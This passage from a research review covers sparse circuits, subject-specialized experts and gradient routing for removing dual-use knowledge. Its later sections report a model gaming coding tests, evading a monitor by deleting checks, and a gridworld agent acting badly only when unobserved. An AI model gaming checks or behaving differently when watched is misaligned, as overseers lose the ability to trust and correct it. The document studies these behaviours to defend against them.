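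To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when every other component was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

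The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. The copied signal makes the model predict a mark of the same kind.

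Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates nesting. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Tests on the complete model confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. As with the discovery about CLIP, understanding a small part of a model made it possible to predict a failure.

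These circuits aren't modules in the sense of parts whose components interact mostly with each other. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses only nine. The components of the bracket circuit have 283, of which it uses even fewer. Some of the neurons also have other roles in ordinary text. But the connections are few enough for researchers to list them all, which is impossible in a dense model. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the big advantage of sparse weights is certainty that the interactions are sparse too.

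Gao calls the computation needed for this certainty a "terrible cost". Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On one common chip, the circuits for solid blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. This fits Seet and colleagues' argument that current hardware discourages localized computation.

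Making a model sparser without changing its size makes it less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They propose training sparse counterparts only for important behaviors, such as deception.

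Such behaviors may not have small circuits even in a sparse model. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum post that announced the work (leogao, 2025), wrote that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description captures.

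### Whether the model uses the circuit

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and that deleting them from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance. This looks like good evidence of exclusivity, at least for tasks this narrow, though a circuit can be sufficient without working the way the model does.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. The circuits were again usually smaller than in a dense model, and they looked interpretable. Drori then tested a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 components that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten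 components.

The search can succeed on nonsense because, in a large network, it can often find a combination of components that happens to leave the desired answer when switched off. Some components also changed roles. One distinguished questions from statements in the reduced model but not in the original.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the sentences Drori used to find the circuit, one name was always male and the other female. There are two ways to get these right:

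- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name

The rules give opposite answers when both names have the same gender. The original model got about 81% of such sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that got almost all of these sentences wrong. An auditor who trusted one of these circuits would usually have predicted the opposite of the model's answer on them.

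Drori blames the search method and doesn't think these results are much evidence about sparse training itself. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar problems and recommended testing circuits with random or adversarial removals, as Braun and colleagues do. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task at all. They asked when each individual weight matters. For each weight in a sample, they found the places in a text where removing it most changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They scored the best rule on new text:

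recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only where the rule applies. The researchers also ran the reverse test, keeping the weight only where the rule does *not* apply, which should recover almost nothing. To count as interpretable, a weight had to score at least 0.75 on the first test and at most 0.25 on the second, and its rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. One weight in the OpenAI model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from".

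| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that holds reliably on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule, so some of the weights without one hardly matter. But most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule, and the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Nearly all the rules refer to one word or its immediate neighbors. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules can't express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some of the unexplained weights may have simple roles that the method can't describe.

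### Experts for whole documents

A mixture of experts is already divided by its architecture. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. For each token, a router gives every expert a probability, and only the experts with the highest probabilities run. In ordinary models, experts tend to specialize in surface patterns such as prepositions, punctuation or proper names, rather than in subjects such as chemistry or law.

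The way these models are trained helps explain this. The router chooses experts separately for each token, so nothing rewards it for keeping a document's tokens together. Training also penalizes uneven use of the experts. Developers often calculate this penalty over only a few documents at a time, and if two of them are about chemistry, sending all their tokens to chemistry experts would use the experts very unevenly. Prepositions and punctuation occur in almost every document, so dividing the work by type of word keeps all the experts in use. Calculating the penalty over many documents removes the pressure to scatter each document's tokens, but doesn't reward the router for grouping them.

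Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, added such a reason. During training, all the tokens in a document have to choose from the same limited pool of experts. If p(i) is the router's probability for expert i on a token, the pool and the new probabilities are:

pool = the d experts with the highest average p(i) over the document

new p(i) = p(i) / (sum of p over the pool) for experts in the pool, and 0 for all others

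Each token then uses the experts in the pool with the highest new probabilities, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two, one expert runs per token, and a document has two tokens:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
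| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. The second token would have used expert 4, but now has to use expert 2, whose new probability is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. Over many documents, this encourages experts that often work together to learn the same subjects. The only extra information training needs is where each document begins and ends, so nobody has to label the subjects.

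EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active on any token. In each layer, the router picks eight of 127 experts for each token, and a shared expert always runs. Wang and colleagues trained the model on a trillion tokens. They calculated the penalty for uneven expert use across many documents at once so that it wouldn't work against the pools.

They also drew a new pool size at random for each document, from 8 to 127. In smaller trial runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on the MMLU exam with 32 experts, 33.6% with all of them and 29.6% with eight. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts, 38.1% with all of them and 33.7% with eight.

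Wang and colleagues say that the complete EMO matches an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data. That is roughly true, though it scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests:

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
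| GSM8K, school math problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO's performance drops much less than the ordinary model's when most of the experts are removed. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the researchers ranked the experts by their average probability on sample questions and deleted the lowest. One prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose a good subset. With 25% of the experts kept, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model lost about 10. With 12.5% kept, the losses were about 3 and 15 points.

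Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so these losses are larger than they look. EMO's score falls from 42.8% to 39.9% when it uses only 12.5% of its experts, a loss of about a sixth of its roughly 18-point margin over guessing. Small subsets also did worse on the exams' catch-all "other" category, as one would expect if each subset mainly serves one subject.

To see what the experts had specialized in, Wang and colleagues grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by which experts the router favored. An AI model then named the groups. In the ordinary model, the names included "prepositions" and "definite articles". In EMO, they included "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections", and most tokens from one document fell into the same group. The early layers were much less divided by subject.

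Such labels show an overseer which texts a group of EMO's experts works on, but they don't make the experts much easier to understand, because each one is still a neural network that nobody has interpreted. The labels are enough for one use that Wang and colleagues propose, flagging cases where a model answers a math question with experts that usually handle creative writing. Such a flag is a presence claim, and it could be useful even if other experts also encode some math knowledge.

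### What remains after removing a subject's experts

Wang and colleagues also suggest switching off the experts for a risky subject, such as biomedicine, when a user doesn't need them, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments kept a subject's experts and deleted the others, which shows that those experts, together with the shared expert and the attention layers, are enough to handle the subject. Switching them off would remove a dangerous subject only if the rest of the model couldn't handle it without them.

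In EMO, knowledge of a subject may not be confined to the experts for that subject. A medical fact can appear in a news report, a novel or a court judgment, and training may store it in the experts for each kind of text. The random pool sizes may add to this duplication, since EMO has to work without whichever experts a document's pool leaves out. The shared expert and the attention layers run on every document, so they can learn from all of them.

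The subsets must also overlap. Wang and colleagues report results for 16 subjects in MMLU. If each subject uses 32 of a layer's 128 experts, the average expert belongs to four subjects (16 × 32 / 128). Deleting the 32 for biology would remove a quarter of the layer, including many experts that chemistry or health also uses. The 16 subsets could avoid overlapping only if each had at most eight experts, and EMO's average MMLU score with eight is 36.1%. Deleting the biology experts can therefore fail to remove biology fully and still damage other subjects.

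Another result suggests that the experts aren't fully independent. The researchers trained a subset of 32 experts further on its own, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did worse than the subset had done alone, so the other experts evidently interfered with what the subset had learned.

Testing exclusivity would be fairly simple. Researchers could delete the biomedical experts, measure how well the remaining model performs on biology and how much its performance on other subjects has dropped, and then retrain it briefly on a little biology. If it recovered much faster than a model with no earlier training in biology learned the subject, the deleted experts weren't the only place where EMO had stored biological knowledge.

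## Confining chosen knowledge to removable parts

In EMO, nobody decides which experts will handle biology, so researchers have to find them after training. Developers could instead set aside part of a network for biology before training and let only that part learn from biology texts. They could then delete that part to remove the model's knowledge of biology.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a training method based on this idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They think that controlling the mechanisms behind a few critical properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception, might be enough to support significant safety guarantees, even without a full understanding of the network.

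### Deciding which weights learn from which text

Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the network's error on some text would rise if the weight increased, so training moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each gradient by a mask that depends on the text:

change in weight = −(learning rate × mask × gradient)

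Suppose a virology text gives a gradient of 0.8 to each of two weights, one inside the part set aside for virology and one outside it. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the mask is 1 for the inside weight and 0 for the outside weight, the inside weight falls by 0.008 and the outside weight doesn't change. The whole network still helps predict the text, so the virology part can rely on general knowledge, such as grammar, without relearning it.

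In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and confined what it learned from 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's error on ordinary educational text even more than on virology papers. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After the researchers retrained the model on two virology examples, its error on virology was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The method had concentrated knowledge of virology in the chosen neurons, but the model also relied on them for ordinary text.

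### Absorption

Developers who can label the virology texts could instead leave them out of training, a method called data filtering. Labels are never complete, though, so a filtered model still learns from the texts the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing can also confine what a model learns from related material that nobody labeled, an effect they call absorption. When they confined learning about the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, that entry also became associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas".

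They suggest that absorption happens in three steps:

1. Labeled texts create features in the assigned part that are also useful for related texts.
2. These features help to predict related texts that have no label, which reduces the error.
3. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it doesn't develop the same features.

Confining chosen knowledge to a removable part works only if that part runs on unlabeled texts. If it is switched off on those texts, the rest of the network has to learn the material.

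Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption using an improved method, selective gradient masking. In each layer they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons for the unwanted subject, then trained the network as follows:

| Text | Does the assigned part run? | Does the assigned part learn? | Does the rest learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | Yes | Yes | No |
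| Labeled as something else | No | No | Yes |
| Unlabeled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Switching off the assigned part for some texts prepares the rest of the network to work without it, so deleting that part later does less damage.

To measure how much of the chosen knowledge leaks into the rest of the network, the researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the part meant to hold Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabeled text. With data filtering, leakage would be 100%, because the model would learn normally from every Spanish text the filter missed. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

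The gradients provide more direct evidence of absorption. Even unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish part. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into it.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Biology is harder to separate from other subjects than Spanish is from English. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used an automatic classifier to label whole articles by subject, so articles about medicine or chemistry contained biology without being labeled as biology.

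They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. On the neighboring subjects, the masked model did better than the strictly filtered one and worse than the weakly filtered one. Masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge, by about as much as losing 6% of the training compute would.

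The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, a standard unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

About 137 million of the training set's 3.7 billion tokens (3.7%) were biology text. Restoring the biology knowledge therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained. This is good evidence that the knowledge was mostly gone, whereas RMU seems only to have suppressed it.

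The comparison with filtering is less clear, because the masked model was also slightly worse at general text, which may have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that the two were equally good at general text, and the later stages of relearning looked much the same. The figures also measure recovery of the whole subject, and recovering one dangerous procedure might take far fewer than 92 million tokens.

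### Switching four subjects on and off

Deleting a part for everyone also denies its knowledge to people who have a legitimate use for it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate filtered model for each group of users, but this would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that produces many versions of a model from one training run.

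GRAM adds several small modules to the MLP in each layer, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the layer computes:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here x is the input to the layer, "core" is the ordinary MLP, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router. During training, the label on each batch of text determines what runs and what learns:

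- **Core batches** contain general text. The core runs and learns from all of them. On some of these batches (20% in the main experiment), one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the model gets used to working with modules on or off.
- **Auxiliary batches** contain text on one sensitive subject. The core and that subject's module both run. The module always learns, but the core and the other shared weights learn only some of the time (50% in the main experiment).

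To measure the results, Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model took to reach the same error / training steps in its whole run

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached the other model's error on virology at step 6,000. The other model's compute ratio for virology is then 0.6. Improvements shrink as training continues, so a slightly higher error can mean a much lower ratio, and a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the other model has lost 40% of its knowledge. For example, if error falls in proportion to steps^−0.1, an error 5% above the ordinary model's final level gives a ratio of 1.05^−10, or about 0.61.

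The researchers first trained a small model on two million children's stories, with modules for four of the 48 topics. They also tried to restore the removed topics by retraining on a few examples:

| Method | Other 44 topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

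GRAM closely matches filtering in every column, while retraining almost completely undoes the effect of the unlearning method. Filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw because most of what helps predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories. When researchers gave GRAM the start of a story about a strange whirring noise, it continued the story with a small alien when the alien module was on and with tiny robots when the module was off.

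Letting the core learn from some sensitive text is a compromise between letting it learn from all of that text and from none. When the core never learned from the four topics, the scores were 0.88 for topics kept and 0.69 for topics removed. Both scores were higher when it always learned from them, at 1.04 and 0.89.

### Dual-use knowledge

In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. They added modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for general text. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did.

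The researchers also trained a model on general text alone and then added a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. This did just as well in the test, so it seems that developers can also confine knowledge by adding it after the main training run, without routing gradients. But GRAM was better at combining subjects. With all four modules on, it predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, while turning on all the adapters made the other model worse at every subject. Four modules that combine freely give 2⁴, or 16, configurations from one training run.

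GRAM also did better when half of the training data had no labels. The researchers treated unlabeled text as general text for filtering and LoRA, whereas in GRAM every module ran on it and learned from it. With all four subjects removed from a 400-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two methods. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute its advantage to absorption, though they haven't tested this directly. They also removed labels regardless of content, but real classifiers are more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous information in an unusual format. Absorption might work less well for those.

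In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the gap between removed and retained knowledge widened as the models grew. The removed knowledge was also harder to restore by retraining in larger models, partly because the researchers used about 500,000 tokens per subject at every size. That amount was about 22% of the smallest model's training data on each subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. Roland and colleagues point out that the scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lose.

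According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Removing single articles

GRAM needs a module for each subject, which would be impractical for millions of separate sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed a similar method, NULLs, at about the same time as GRAM and described it in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source.

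Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which run on every article, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. The article's title determines a random but fixed set of 100 sink neurons that also run. Two articles share an average of only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sink neurons, but each sink neuron runs on about 75,000 articles, so only the combination is distinctive to an article. Knowledge can therefore be removable even though it has no neurons of its own, much as two quantities can share neurons and still lie along separate directions.

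Ghosal and colleagues train the model without blocking any gradients. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, and these updates interfere with one another. An article's sink neurons receive updates from far fewer articles. A fact that appears in only one article therefore tends to be stored in that article's sinks, while facts that many articles repeat tend to be stored in the shared neurons. When the researchers replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts unique to the original article and kept those that other articles also contained. Two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

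### Control without understanding

Developers can delete a GRAM module without knowing what any neuron in it does. This resembles Ngo's proposal for module pruning, but they don't have to search for the module because they decided where it would be. Their evidence that the knowledge is gone comes from how they trained the model and from attempts to restore the knowledge, not from a circuit diagram.

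The method produces a kind of functional modularity, but only in one direction. The core keeps its general abilities when the virology module is removed, whereas the module is useless without the core. The module also isn't encapsulated, because it receives everything the core has computed in earlier layers. The core itself can be as tangled as any other network, so an auditor looking for a hidden aim would learn nothing about the core from virology being separate.

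Developers could also use a module as a monitor. Cloud and colleagues suggest treating strong activity in a confined module as a sign that the model is using the corresponding ability, which could prompt a check on whether the user is authorized. Developers would still have to measure how often the module becomes active for innocent reasons.

### Confining a trait

To confine knowledge of virology, developers need texts about virology, but no equivalent collection exists for deception. Novels and court reports describe many lies, but a model that learns from them mostly learns about people, and removing what it learned might make it naive without making it honest. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, lists confining traits such as dishonesty and flattery as a goal, but acknowledges that texts reflecting an abstract concept also contain much that a model ought to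 learn.

Developers may do better to label a model's own behavior. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a short program and a test for it. It could cheat by writing a test that any program would pass, by deleting the check that it had used each number only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor could detect only the first trick.

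When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped writing empty tests but deleted the check in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. In the researchers' method, GRAFT, the monitor doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it. They added two sets of neurons to the model, one of them removable, and let only the removable set learn from attempts the monitor flagged. The other set also trained on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat. Before the researchers deleted the removable set, the model wrote empty tests in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they added the same neurons but didn't limit which ones learned from flagged attempts, the model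 still cheated about 22% of the time.

In this experiment, the tricks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common, so absorption had little to capture. Six simpler environments provided a better test. In one, the model earned extra points for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". GRAFT suppressed undetected cheating in all six, although here the researchers also used penalties when training the model without its removable neurons.

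This shows that gradient routing can work on some behavioral traits, but deception raises further difficulties because a deceptive model might recognize when it is being monitored. Cloud and colleagues tested a simple version of this with a small network that moved around a grid and whose input showed which squares were observed. With ordinary training, the network learned to avoid forbidden squares when they were observed and to seek out nearby ones when they weren't. With gradient routing, the researchers could switch off the part responsible for going to forbidden squares, and the remaining network did fairly well even when only 1% of squares were observed.

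But the network in that test visited forbidden squares during training, and the labels covered some of those visits. If a model never acts deceptively in training, or does so only in ways no monitor detects, there is nothing to label. Absorption might capture undetected lies that resemble detected ones, but there is less reason to expect it to capture deception that works differently. Any computation that deception shares with honest explanation also has to stay in the model.

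### Whether a model could work it out again

Removing what a model learned from certain texts, or filtering those texts out of its training data, doesn't prevent it from inferring the same facts from the rest of the data. Ghosal and colleagues found that a model retrained without a particular Wikipedia article could still predict some facts that appeared only in that article. They call these "inferred facts", and their removal method left them in place too.

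This could matter more for dangerous subjects as models improve. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is general biology, and a model capable of original research might work out some of the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. In that case, developers would have to choose between a model that is worse at biology and one that can reconstruct part of what they removed.

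A user could also put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to this, and recommend using the method as one of several layers of defense. A model with internet access might look the information up itself.

These experiments on removing knowledge mostly measured how well a model predicted text. None measured whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous project. A model can be bad at predicting virology papers and still reason its way through a virology problem. To claim that a dangerous ability is absent, developers would have to delete the module and then test the model on demanding tasks, with the documents and tools that a determined user would have.
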